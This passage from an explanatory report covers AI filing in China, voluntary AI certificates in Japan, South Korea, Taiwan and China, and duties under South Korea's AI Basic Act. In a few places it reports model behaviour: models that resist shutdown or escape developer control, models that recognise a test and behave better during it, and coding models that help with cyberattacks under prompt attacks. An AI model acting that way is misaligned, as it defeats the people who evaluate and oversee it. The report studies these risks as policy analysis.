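Scholars disagree about whether the fuller filing is a registration or, in effect, a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, wrote that many AI firms merely had to register their security assessments with local offices of the CAC, instead of obtaining a licence before launch. She based this on lawyers' observations up to late 2023. Sheehan holds that regulators turned registration into something close to a licensing regime by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe.

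The wording of the rules supports Zhang's description. The 2023 measures refer back to a procedure that lets a company file ten working days after launch, so filing under it is plainly not a request for permission. The description also fits the local route for software applications that call a filed model, and that route now accounts for more than two-fifths of the combined total.

For a company that offers its own model to the public, however, the evidence supports Sheehan. Officials test the product before launch and can keep it offline until they are satisfied. The vendors on Taobao offer a refund if the CAC rejects an application, which they would have little reason to do if acceptance were automatic. One of Bit Wise's lawyers pointed out that a company cannot really "fail", since it can adjust its model and try again, but its product stays off the market in the meantime, even if the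 revisions take a year.

Whether the process is called a licence may matter more to the company than to the public. Under China's Administrative Licensing Law, an agency that refuses a licence must give written reasons and tell the applicant how to challenge the decision. If an office keeps asking for revisions instead of refusing, the company may have no decision to challenge. Some Chinese scholars would prefer an open licensing system. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that a model law from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences proposes licences for high-risk AI activities. The government has not published its own draft.

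### Political content and severe risks

Critics object that the filing mainly tests whether a chatbot is politically acceptable. Nobody outside the process knows exactly what officials ask, but all the insiders Bit Wise spoke to expected content control to be the main focus. ChinaTalk adds that leading Chinese companies have done badly on tests of severe risks, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, and that regulators have done little in response.

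The standard's minimum question counts support the criticism. A question bank needs at least 400 questions on eight risks to "socialist core values", which range from subversion and separatism to violence and pornography, and at least 450 on discrimination. The standard's list of 31 risks does not include helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, or a model evading human control. It does not require questions about these, though an examiner might count some of them as promoting terrorism or endangering someone's health.

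The law professor Zhang Linghan, who is listed as a drafter of the standard, has described a similar gap. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* summarises an interview in which she said that Chinese rules for the most advanced AI do not require regular red-teaming (adversarial testing). They rely mainly on researchers to act ethically and report problems to the government in time.

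Signs of change appeared in 2026. A state-backed testing institution added severe risks to its voluntary benchmark, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In July the authorities began work on their own safety benchmark, but the concerns mentioned in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) are data leaks and invented facts, which are more ordinary problems. Version 3.0 of the governance framework, which discusses models that resist shutdown, followed in September. The same month, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the country's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the combination of AI with biology as risks.

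Filing can also cover new kinds of product, such as AI companions, which imitate a friend or partner. Rules on AI companions took effect on 15 July 2026, and the CAC's October total includes one newly filed companion service.

Attention to severe risks has so far mostly produced guidance and voluntary tests, and the filing standard still lists the same 31 risks. Officials could easily add more, because they already have access to models before launch and can delay them, but they would need different questions and examiners who understand biology or computer security. Even then, the filing would miss some dangers, because companies do not have to file models they use only internally. Such a model could still escape its developer's control or help a malicious employee.

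### What the public learns

The published lists include only services that passed. Bit Wise found no good data on how many models had not passed, and the CAC does not publish the scores of those that did. The 1,245 listed services might have come from 1,300 applicants or from 3,000, so the lists don't show how hard the test is to pass. In May 2024 the Chinese news site 36Kr estimated that about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed the filing. This was not a pass rate, because 60 of the models came from research institutions that may never have wanted to offer them to the public.

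Chinese developers rarely publish safety test results themselves. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers had released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 models (3.6%), and only nine models had results available by launch day, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The firm noted that companies might have tested in private. For chatbots open to the Chinese public since 2023, they almost certainly did, because the required filing includes a self-assessment, and the CAC holds the results.

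A hospital director who sees a filing number on a chatbot can tell that the model behind it got through the procedure, but not what it scored, how many rounds it needed or whether anyone asked it about chest pain. The number is of some use, because a developer that could not meet the minimum would probably not have one, but it does not help her choose between two filed chatbots.

Publishing the test questions would let developers train their models on them, and publishing failed answers would release statements that the CAC wants to keep from the public. The CAC could still publish the number of applications, the typical number of rounds and each model's score for every group of risks without revealing any questions or answers.

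## Certificates for AI products and companies

A developer can apply for a certificate if it wants to show customers more than a Chinese filing number. Almost all AI certificates in East Asia are voluntary, so their use depends on whether buyers care about them.

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) explains that certificates matter to buyers because a developer knows far more about its system than any customer does. Some faults emerge only from many observations. A hospital cannot tell in a week whether a chatbot gives worse advice to speakers of a dialect, but an assessor can by asking the same 500 questions in the dialect and in the standard language. Other facts are never visible from outside, such as how thoroughly the developer tested the chatbot before selling it. The paper calls these "Potemkin attributes", after the sham villages of Russian legend.

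Careful developers lose sales when buyers don't know how safe each product is. A company that spends a year on safety tests has to charge more than a rival that skips them, and a hospital that cannot tell which product is safer will buy the cheaper one. A certificate lets the careful company prove that it tested its product, which also gives the rival a reason to improve.

### When a certificate is worth having

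How much a buyer learns from a certificate depends on how the assessor works. In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 medical chatbots are safe. One assessor runs its own tests, while another mostly reads what the developers send. Both certify 57 of the safe chatbots, but they differ in how many unsafe ones they certify.

| Assessor's method | Safe chatbots certified | Unsafe chatbots certified | Share of certified chatbots that are safe |
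|---|---|---|---|
| Runs its own tests | 57 of 60 | 4 of 40 | 93% |
| Reads the developer's documents | 57 of 60 | 28 of 40 | 67% |

A hospital that picked a chatbot at random would get a safe one 60% of the time. Picking one certified by the second assessor would raise that only to 67%, although the two assessors' certificates might look identical on a website.

For a certificate to be reliable, several things have to be true:

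- The standard is specific enough for two assessors to reach the same verdict.
- The assessor understands AI, does not depend on the applicant and gathers its own evidence.
- The certificate names the version of the system that the assessor tested.
- The certificate expires, and the assessor checks again before renewing it.
- The certifier withdraws the certificate, publicly, if the system later fails.

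Cihon and colleagues stress independent evidence and repeated assessment. They add that failure must have consequences for the applicant, such as lost sales or a damaged reputation, and that the process must not be so burdensome that it deters good developers.

The evidence that certificates change behaviour comes mainly from fields older than AI. Companies certified under ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, tend to have better practices, and companies with those practices tend to perform better environmentally. But cleaner companies may also be more willing to apply. Malta launched a voluntary certificate for AI systems in summer 2020, and nobody had applied for it by the time Cihon and colleagues wrote about it.

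### A certified company with an unsafe chatbot

The most widely used AI certificate covers organisations rather than products. Auditors award it under ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 management standard that Japan and South Korea have adopted. LRQA's *ISO 42001 컴플라이언스 체크리스트*, a checklist from a company that sells such audits, goes through the standard's clauses on leadership, planning, operation and improvement. The standard's annex adds controls on areas such as data, impact assessments and suppliers. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year.

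Suppose the company behind the hospital chatbot applies for a certificate. It has an AI policy, a register of risks, a responsible manager and a written procedure for releases. The procedure sets a target of recognising 90% of heart attacks. The chatbot recognises 930 out of 1,000, the manager signs the release and the company files the result. An auditor finds that the company followed its procedure, and the company gets the certificate.

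In a hospital where 200 people with heart attacks consult the chatbot each year, it would miss about 14 of them (200 × 0.07). A product standard with a pass mark of 990 out of 1,000 would have kept the chatbot off the hospital's website. The auditor might well have questioned such a low target, but ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organisation set its own target and has no maximum for missed heart attacks.

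The certificate has some value because a company that records incidents and has to review them is more likely to notice the 14 patients. A test before release cannot show whether the company will notice them. Cihon and colleagues rated third-party certificates for organisations highly for accuracy, because auditors have long experience of checking organisations, but gave them only a medium rating for whether the criteria achieve their purpose. These ratings were their own judgments, based on seven programmes and proposals, none from East Asia.

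Buyers should also read the certificate's scope. A company can have one division audited and leave out another, so a certificate for its translation software does not cover the team that builds its medical chatbot.

Certifiers also have to be checked, and *適合性評価サブワーキンググループ（適合性評価 SWG） 2025 年度活動報告書* (2026), a report from Japan's AI Safety Institute, a state-backed body that studies AI risks, describes how this works in Japan. An international standard for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001 came out in July 2025. ISMS-AC, a Japanese accreditation body, then began accepting applications and in January 2026 accredited two certifiers, the Japanese arms of SGS and TÜV Rheinland. Several organisations in Japan now hold certificates from them. South Korea, the United States and some other countries had started before the standard came out. Microsoft and Google are among the companies that already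 hold certificates.

### South Korea's many marks

South Korea has gone further than Japan in certifying individual AI products. The Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), the industry standards body that publishes the guidebooks on trustworthy AI, also runs a voluntary scheme called Certification of AI Trustworthiness (CAT). TTA's 2023 general guidebook on trustworthy development is fairly detailed. NIST (2024), the American standards institute, compared it with its own risk framework and counted 67 items for developers to verify.

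Monster, a program that interviews job applicants and analyses their answers and manner, holds a CAT certificate. According to Venture Square's *Muhayu 'Monster' acquires AI reliability check and certification 1.0*, TTA examined properties including safety, explainability, fairness and robustness. About 700 companies use Monster or a sister product that reads written applications. Employment assessments that significantly affect people's rights count as high-impact AI under the AI Basic Act, which CSET translated as *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

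Job applicants, like the hospital's patients, bear the risk of a product that someone else chose. Employers can learn from the certificate that TTA looked at bias. But Venture Square's article gives no figure for how often Monster scores equally good applicants differently because of their sex or age, so neither applicants nor employers can judge how much bias TTA was willing to accept.

In July 2026, the telecoms company KT obtained a certificate under CAT 2.0, the newer version of the scheme, for a 32-billion-parameter language model that it sells to businesses. KT already had a certificate for the model's predecessor and returned to TTA to have the new version certified, as buyers should want. In *KTCorporation Obtains Reliability Certification for Super-Large AI ‘Mideum K 2.5 Pro’*, Yun (2026) reports that the model completed about 87% of the tasks on a benchmark for AI that operates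 other software. The article gives no safety score, fee or expiry date. A business could use the article to compare KT's model with its rivals on performance but not on safety.

TTA gives the same certificate to organisations. In May 2026 it certified how the Gyeonggi provincial government manages AI. DigitalToday, a Korean news site, reports that TTA used ISO/IEC 38507, an international standard on AI governance, and reviewed decision-making, data use, organisational culture, compliance and risk management. But a resident who saw the CAT mark beside a provincial chatbot might easily think TTA had tested the chatbot.

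Other Korean marks add to the confusion:

- TTA's older Good Software certificate covers functionality, reliability and security. As Park (2026), in *Plateer Co., Ltd. Earns GS Certification Grade 1*, reports, an AI agent platform received the top grade in July 2026, which gives it priority in government purchasing.
- Another TTA certificate covers how easy an AI product is to use. The Korea Times reports that it has 20 criteria, such as how quickly people learn the product and how it responds to errors.
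- The Korean Standards Association certifies the quality of AI products under the name AI+. The first recipients, in 2020, included LG CNS and the air-conditioner maker Otek Carrier, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Pyojun Association Holds World's First AI Certification Award Ceremony*.
- In March 2026 the association and Nemko, a Norwegian testing company, gave Samsung an AI+ certificate and what Nemko Digital's *Samsung Earns Korea's First AI Trust Mark Certification* (2026) calls the country's first AI Trust Mark.

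Counting ISO/IEC 42001, a Korean buyer may see at least six marks on AI products and companies. A product could receive the usability certificate even if it gives dangerous advice.

South Korea's AI Basic Act encourages certification without requiring it. *Korea's New AI Law* (Lee-Makiyama, Parc and Lozano) explains that providers of high-impact AI should "endeavour" to have it inspected and certified in advance, and that users should give priority to certified systems. The science minister may support organisations that seek certification voluntarily, according to Chambers and Partners' *A Blueprint for AI Governance*. The Asia Business Daily reports that the government plans to help with the cost.

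Public purchasing could have more effect than any of this, since Malta's experience suggests that a certificate needs customers who ask for it. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes a draft decree that would create a procedure for confirming which AI products public bodies should consider first. Companies will then look for the cheapest way to qualify. If a certificate for quality or usability were enough, public purchasing would reward those qualities and do little for safety.

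### Japan and Taiwan

Japan has no certificate yet for the safety of an AI system as such, but it does certify some related products. The Japan Quality Assurance Organization certifies personal care robots against a physical safety standard, and a government-backed label called JC-STAR covers the security of internet-connected devices, but neither scheme covers the soundness of a chatbot's medical advice.

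Japan AISI set up a working group of accreditation bodies, certifiers and standards organisations to consider what an AI certificate should cover. The group thought a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 could not by itself show that an organisation governs its AI well. It was also doubtful about the usual practice of assessing organisations, products and people separately and only once, because AI services keep changing and often involve several companies.

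The group used teams of people and AI as its test case and listed six things an assessor might examine: the service, the machine, the person, the team, the organisation and the interaction between person and machine. Members leaned towards judging the service by combining ISO/IEC 42001 with separate assessments of the machine and the person. In the hospital, an assessor would examine the chatbot, the nurse who checks its "stay at home" answers, and the hospital's rules for deciding between them. The combination makes sense because a nurse who does not know what the chatbot tends to miss may approve its mistakes, even if both would pass separate tests.

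The group has not settled who would own such a scheme and considers this a question for the ministries. ISO/IEC 42007, an international framework for assessing AI systems, is still in preparation, and the group does not expect certifiers to use it much directly. Japan therefore seems unlikely to have a certificate for AI products soon.

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs opened an AI Product and System Evaluation Center in December 2023. The centre started with language models, and its criteria include accuracy, safety, fairness, privacy and security. Evaluation is voluntary, so companies can sell a product without it, but buyers can use the results as evidence.

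### China's test rounds

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, runs China's best-known voluntary tests. It launched its safety benchmark in April 2024 and recruits companies with an industry alliance. For the 2026 round, ChinAI reports that companies could register products for tests in June and July, and that CAICT would then issue certificates and publish results.

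The round has five categories. Some clearly concern safety or security, such as the tests of coding models and AI smartphones. Others are further from what a foreign reader would expect of a safety certificate. One covers agents that automate security work, and another includes an assessment of how much coding an AI does autonomously. A high score in these might show that a product is useful but not that it is safe. The word *anquan* can cover all of these categories, so a buyer would need to know which test a CAICT certificate refers to.

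ChinAI's *Abandoned?* checked three Chinese safety benchmarks in mid-2025. CAICT was publishing new results for its benchmark every quarter, though without attributing scores to companies. The operators of SuperCLUE-Safety, however, had not added models since January 2024, and the web page for Flames, from the Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University, had not changed since December 2023.

The first round of tests included questions about whether a model sought power or was hostile to humanity, while the update for early 2025 dealt only with hallucination, or inventing facts. In one set of hallucination tests, all 15 models hallucinated more than 10% of the time, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. ChinAI's writer, Jeffrey Ding, first concluded that the benchmark was shrinking, but he later corrected this because he had missed CAICT's tests of coding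 models.

The industry ministry began work on another benchmark in July 2026. Chen reports that a research centre under the ministry will build it, using automated stress tests and human reviewers, and that it will cover 31 risks in five categories. GB/T 45654-2025, the standard behind the compulsory filing, also lists 31 risks in five groups, so the new benchmark may be a common way to test for the risks on that list. That would help companies prepare for the filing, but it would add little for a hospital worried about risks that aren't on the list.

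### Fifteen coding models

In July 2025, CAICT tested 15 coding models that anyone can download: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu AI and two from DeepSeek. It checked whether the models wrote faulty code and whether they helped with cyberattacks. CAICT published the full results on misuse that November, and AI Safety in China summarises them.

| What the models had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Write code from a description | Non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without changes |
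| Resist advanced prompt attacks, which try to get round a model's safeguards | Models refused less than 40% of the time |
| Rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose | Models resisted 53.7% of the time |
| Explain code in words | Models made errors, but CAICT saw less potential for misuse |

CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high.

A success rate of 32.7% can understate the risk because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had the same independent chance, five attempts would produce working attack code at least once 86% of the time (1 − 0.673⁵ ≈ 0.86). Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses once is likely to refuse a similar request, but an attacker can also learn from a refusal and change the wording. Certifiers could report how often a model complies within, say, ten attempts.

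The main weakness of the round is that CAICT named the three developers but made most of the scores anonymous. A software company choosing among the 15 models would know that 11 carried a medium or high risk, but not which ones. The developers also avoided most of the embarrassment that, according to Cihon and colleagues, makes a test worth passing. CAICT may have thought that companies would stop cooperating if it attached their names to the scores, but it needed their cooperation less than usual because it could download the models itself.

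### Assessors and the companies that pay them

A certifier funded by applicants' fees has a reason to be lenient, because if it fails too many applicants, the rest may go to a competitor. Cihon and colleagues saw this danger in a planned Danish label for data ethics and IT security, for which one organisation would set the criteria, review applications and carry out limited audits, all funded by certification fees.

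TTA also combines several of these roles. It wrote the guidebooks, issued the country's first industry standard for trustworthy AI with the science ministry (Shin & Kim, 2023), and certifies products itself. TTA employees had argued for a certification service in *Trends of Artificial Intelligence Product Certification Programs* (Shin, Kwak and colleagues, 2023), on the grounds that experts must evaluate the risks of AI products and that users must be told the results. The argument is good, but TTA stood to gain from it. The announcements about Monster and KT's model also do not meet the requirement to tell users the results, since neither includes the results of a safety test.

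In China, testers and companies are connected through the industry alliance and joint work. The ministry's research centre invited companies to help build the benchmark it may later use to judge them. CAICT tested DeepSeek's R1 model with Ant Group, and ChinAI reports that they found sensitive content in 6% of its reasoning. Ant develops its own models, so it was helping to test a competitor's model. There is no sign that this affected the result, but an independent tester would have avoided the potential conflict of interest.

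A certificate can be trustworthy even when the company being certified pays for it. Manufacturers, for example, have long paid to have electrical goods tested for fire safety, and people trust the resulting marks. But an AI certifier's mistakes can stay hidden for longer, so its reputation protects buyers less. If a faulty kettle starts a fire, an insurer will investigate, whereas a patient whom a chatbot wrongly sent home may never find out why she got worse.

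Accreditation helps guard against incompetent certifiers and, to some extent, lenient ones. ISMS-AC, which accredits Japanese certifiers, is itself open to regular review by its foreign counterparts. Cihon and colleagues also suggest that penalties and liability can restrain companies that certify themselves. A government that already plans to subsidise certificates, as South Korea's does, could choose the assessor for each product at random, so that applicants couldn't shop around for a lenient one. It could also pay a second laboratory to retest one product in 20 and publish how often the two results differed.

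### Models that have seen the test

Memorised questions can inflate a score. Suppose a model gives safe answers to 80% of questions it has never seen, but has memorised safe answers to 60% of a test bank. It would score 92% on that bank (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8) and pass a test with a pass mark of 90%, although its behaviour with real users has barely changed. This can happen without cheating, because the questions may have been on a web page that the developer collected for training data.

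Assessors can detect memorisation by adding new questions. On 200 new questions, the model would score about 80%, give or take three percentage points for chance (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028). A 12-point gap between its scores on old and new questions would be hard to explain any other way. New questions cost money and make it harder to compare results between years, but an assessor can keep some old questions for comparison and base the certificate on the new ones.

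Certification criteria become outdated, as test questions do. CAICT found that one Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content 200% more often under attack, which tests designed for older models might not have detected. Cihon and colleagues recommend that a group of experts review the criteria regularly, that the programme set aside money for research, and that it end automatically if nobody updates the criteria. The last recommendation is the best, because models can otherwise keep getting impressive scores for years on an abandoned benchmark such as Flames.

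One risk in TC260's latest framework is that a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. New questions do not help much against this. An assessor would have to compare the test results with records of real use, with patients' names removed.

### Keeping up with updates

KT's solution was to get a separate certificate for each new version. This works when a company releases a large model once or twice a year. But a hospital chatbot may change every week, as its developer rewrites its instructions, adds a source of medical information or replaces the underlying model. If each change needed a full assessment, the developer might stop reporting changes to the certifier.

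Japan AISI discusses a possible compromise called joint certification, which the accounting firm EY and Microsoft first proposed for privacy. The certifier would audit the company's management in the usual way and assess the controls on its products under the stricter rules for product certificates. Microsoft has promoted the idea in the committees that write the international standards. Since Microsoft is a likely customer for such a certificate, other experts should carefully examine how demanding it would be, but the idea addresses a real problem.

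Under a joint certificate for the chatbot, the assessor could run the heart attack test before the first release and check that the developer reruns it automatically after every change. The developer would have to report any score below 990 out of 1,000, and return for a full assessment if it replaced the underlying model or let the chatbot do something new, such as cancel appointments. The assessor would also make an unannounced check once or twice a year. Small changes would cost the developer almost nothing, and the hospital would know that someone had tested the version its patients were using.

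Japan AISI's working group wants assessment to continue throughout a service's life and has suggested that certifiers might one day combine the results into a grade. It has not yet published a procedure for doing so.

### Safety as Fung meant it

Pascale Fung was thinking of healthcare when she complained in 2017 that nobody certified the safety of AI. Companies can now obtain certificates with "trustworthiness" or "safety" in their names, but none of those described above provides the information a hospital director needs about a chatbot. The director needs to know that an independent assessor tested the same version on patients' descriptions of symptoms, and how many emergencies it missed.

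The reason is partly technical. KT sells its model for many kinds of work, and nobody can test a general model for every use. A certifier can check whether the model resists common attacks or invents facts, but only a test of the finished chatbot can show how it responds to a user who reports chest pain. Medical experts would also have to agree on an acceptable number of missed heart attacks. Publishing that number would be uncomfortable, and an AI standards body has little authority to set it alone.

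Fung's comparison with doctors also applies after certification. Once doctors have passed their examinations, they work under supervision, and an authority can take away their licence if they harm patients. The reports on the certificates for Monster, KT's model and Gyeonggi province do not mention what would make TTA withdraw them. Until certifiers publish such rules, a hospital would do well to write its own into the purchase contract, requiring the developer to show the test results for the current version, repeat the test after major changes, and take the chatbot offline if it scores below the agreed mark.

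## Binding law or voluntary guidance

A hospital that writes safety terms into its purchase contract protects only its own patients, and only if the developer accepts them. A law could set the same terms for every hospital in a country. South Korea has passed a law with duties and fines, though the duties are mild and it has not started imposing the fines. Japan's and Taiwan's laws put nearly all their duties on the government, and Hong Kong relies on guidelines. Mainland China has many binding rules on AI but no single statute covering it.

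### What the Korean Act requires

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Most of it is industrial policy, such as support for research, data centres and start-ups. Only six of its original 43 articles place obligations on businesses, according to *South Korea hopes to become AI leader* (Mulrenan, 2026). These appear to be Articles 31 to 36 in the English list of articles from KLRI (2026), a state institute for legal research. A presidential decree supplies the numbers and procedures. The science ministry's guidelines explain the law but are not binding, according to *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Eichen).

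The duties fall on companies that develop AI and on companies that offer products or services built on someone else's AI. A hospital that puts a chatbot on its website for patients probably belongs to the second group. A company whose staff only use a chatbot to summarise documents does not, as 이 (2026) explains in *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*. Whoever receives the product or service is a "user" and has no duties.

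A company that offers generative or high-impact AI must tell users in advance that the product runs on AI, for example in the contract, the manual or on the screen. It must also label what generative AI produces. Under the decree, an ordinary text or picture may carry either a visible label or one that only software can read, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). A deepfake, meaning a sound, picture or video that people could take for real, needs a label they can clearly recognise. Companies are exempt if the use of AI is obvious or they use it only for internal work. The ministry's guidance is less strict for output that stays inside a chatbot or game than for files that users can download, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters. China's labelling standard is stricter because it calls for both a visible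 label and a hidden one.

The heavier duties apply to high-impact AI, which must meet two conditions. First, it must be used in a listed area. CSET's translation of the statute names ten: energy, drinking water, healthcare, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis for criminal investigations, judgments such as hiring and lending, transport, government decisions that affect the public, and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add more by decree. Second, it must significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. In *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, a newspaper column under the byline 정 (2026), the lawyer Lee Geun-woo lists the factors in the ministry's guidelines: how far a harm would spread, how serious and frequent it would be, and how much a person actually intervenes.

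The company makes this judgment itself before releasing the product. If it is unsure, it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT. Under the ministry's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an answer generally takes 30 days, and the ministry can extend that once by another 30. The ministry finalised the decree largely as drafted.

### Very large models and foreign companies

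Article 32 adds safety duties for developers of the most powerful systems. They must find, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to accidents, and send the results to the science minister. According to ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026), a system falls under the article only if its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, it uses state-of-the-art technology, and it poses a risk of broad and serious effects on life, safety or basic rights.

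A common estimate of the calculations needed to train a language model is six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training data. KT's certified model has 32 billion parameters. If KT had trained it on 10 trillion tokens, an invented figure, the total would be 6 × 3.2 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁴. That is about 2% of the Korean threshold and about a fifth of the European Union's, which is a tenth as high. The article is therefore aimed at a handful of the world's largest models. A hospital chatbot built on a model like KT's would fall far below the threshold even if its advice were dangerous, and only the rules on high-impact and generative AI would apply to it.

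Foreign companies have the same duties if their systems affect users in Korea. A company with no office there must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of three criteria:

- Its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $660 million).
- Its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won.
- It had on average more than a million Korean users a day over the last three months of the year.

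A foreign company must also appoint a representative in Korea if the ministry has fined it for ignoring an order. Korean companies complain, Mulrenan reports, that the law binds all of them but only the larger foreign companies. Legally, that is true only of the duty to appoint a representative, but the complaint has some merit because the ministry will struggle to enforce anything against a small foreign company with no one in Korea to receive its letters. The privacy regulator had similar trouble in 2025 when it tried to reach DeepSeek by email.

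### One hiring tool

Suppose a software company in Seoul sells a tool that scores recorded job interviews and ranks the applicants. A hospital uses it to hire nurses, and a recruiter invites the top 40 of 400 applicants to meet her.

Hiring is a listed area, so the company has to assess whether the tool's effect is significant. It almost certainly is, which would make the tool high-impact. Lee Geun-woo contrasts an AI that corrects typing errors in a CV, which helps a person decide, with one that scores and ranks applicants, which in effect chooses who is rejected. The hospital's recruiter made no decision about the other 360 people, even if the company argues that she makes the final decision. Lee warns that a person's sign-off is a weak defence if that person simply copies the ranking.

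The table shows what the company must then do. The sanctions come from DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*.

| Duty | What it means for this company | If the company fails |
|---|---|---|
| Prior review (Article 33) | It checks whether the tool is high-impact and should keep a record of its reasons | No direct sanction |
| Advance notice (Article 31) | It tells the hospital that the tool runs on high-impact AI | Fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) |
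| Safety and reliability (Article 34) | It plans for risks, explains the tool's main criteria, protects users, puts a person in charge and keeps the documents for five years | Order to correct; fine of up to 30 million won only if it ignores the order |
| Impact assessment (Article 35) | It tries to assess how the tool affects basic rights | None, but public bodies should prefer products with an assessment |

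The company also has to publish the main points of its plans on its website or at its premises, excluding trade secrets, with the name and contact details of the person who supervises the tool. Under the draft decree, the impact assessment would cover which groups the tool affects, which of their rights are at stake, how employers use the results and how the company would compensate for any loss. The ministry gives the example of a company that discriminates against job seekers because of their sex.

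The value of the required human supervision depends on what the supervisor does. If the hospital's recruiter watched a random 36 of the 360 rejected interviews and found four people she would have invited, she could estimate that the tool had wrongly turned away about 40 (4/36 × 360). This would take her perhaps two working days. But the measures the law firms list do not include checking a sample, and a company could probably comply by naming a supervisor who never watches an interview.

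The applicants have the weakest position. The notice goes to the hospital because it is the user. Article 3 gives people affected by an AI system a right to a clear explanation, as far as is technically and reasonably possible, but DLA Piper does not list a breach of Article 3 among the grounds for an investigation, order or fine. An applicant could look up the published plans on the company's website, but only if she knew that the hospital had used an AI tool and which one it was.

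The hospital itself has no duties here, since it uses the tool internally. It probably has duties for the chatbot on its website, because it offers that service to patients.

### The year without fines

The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year, until 22 January 2027 at the earliest. During that period it will investigate only in exceptional cases, such as a death or a violation of human rights. It has also set up a help desk for companies. In December 2025 the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). The software company in the example is therefore already breaking the law if it skips the notice, although the ministry is unlikely to fine it yet.

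Enforcement will be mild even afterwards. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) stresses that a breach of the high-impact duties brings an order to comply rather than an immediate fine. A critique published by IAPP argues that the government neutralised the law by delaying its consequences and narrowing its reach, and quotes official documents that aim for an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The critique describes 2026 fairly. Amazon Web Services, which has an interest in mild rules, praised the same approach as a model for other countries in *한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례* (심, 2026).

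### Support in July, complaints all year

The Assembly amended the Act in December 2025, before it came into force. The parts that needed a new decree took effect on 21 July 2026, and most of them promote AI. Public bodies must now give priority to AI products when they buy goods and services. The government can pay part or all of the cost of AI services for people who have difficulty using them. Universities and companies can set up AI research institutes with the ministry's permission.

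According to Shin & Kim's account of the draft decree, a product gets priority in government purchasing if the Korean AI promotion association, a body set up under the Act, confirms that it uses AI. Shin & Kim describe no check of safety or quality. A hiring tool could therefore get priority without anyone having checked whether it treats women fairly. Article 35 separately directs public bodies to prefer high-impact products that have an impact assessment, and officials will have to decide how much weight to give each preference.

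The draft also widened the definition of "AI-vulnerable groups" to include job seekers, farmers, women returning to work and employees of small firms outside the Seoul region. These groups get a say in policy and may receive subsidies. Job seekers, for example, may get help paying for a chatbot that improves their CVs, but the amendments give them no new rights when an AI tool ranks those CVs.

Businesses mostly complain that they cannot tell what applies to them. CCIA (2025), an American association of technology companies, objected to the draft decree's transparency duties, its process for deciding what is high-impact and its impact assessment requirements. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank, criticised broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers". These were predictions, but the complaints continued after the text was final. Edaily,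 a Korean newspaper, found industry still unhappy with the high-impact criteria after six months. In November 2026 the lawyer Kang Ji-won told an audience in Seoul that it was unclear who bears which duties, and that there was too little procedure for settling liability when an autonomous AI causes an accident (ZDNet Korea, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*, 2026).

Lee Geun-woo writes that a car parts maker enters hiring, one of the listed areas, when it uses AI to screen applicants. Two weeks earlier, a colleague at the same law firm wrote that internal use alone does not make a company an AI business operator. Both statements can be true, because a system can be in a listed area while the company using it has no duties. But a personnel manager who read both columns could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

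Civil society groups object to the same boundary for the opposite reason. In the interview *'영향받는 자'의 권리* (2026), Chang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights calls the exemption of hospitals and companies that use AI the law's biggest problem. Her examples of people who need rights are a patient whose doctors use a cancer detection tool and a job applicant whose prospective employer screens with AI. She wants people to be able to find out whether a developer has trained on their data and to opt out. She also wants a regulator with the power to investigate algorithms, and she wants the National Human Rights Commission involved in impact assessments because the science ministry's main concern is industry.

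Chang's argument is stronger in the hiring case. The software company can test its tool for bias in general, but only the hospital knows whom it rejected and can have someone watch those interviews. A law that puts every duty on the seller therefore leaves out the party with the evidence. Extending all the duties to every user would go too far, since a small clinic cannot write a risk management plan for each program it buys. Requiring users to tell applicants that AI ranks them, and to have a person review a rejection on request, would cover most of the gap.

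Members of the Assembly introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (안, 2026). One would classify AI that assigns work or manages staff as high-impact. Others would allow the state to designate models that threaten national security, require companies to set limits on what an AI agent may do, and drop the labelling duty for simple edits such as colour correction. As of early August, the bills were at the committee or public notice stage.

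### The ethics principles of August 2026

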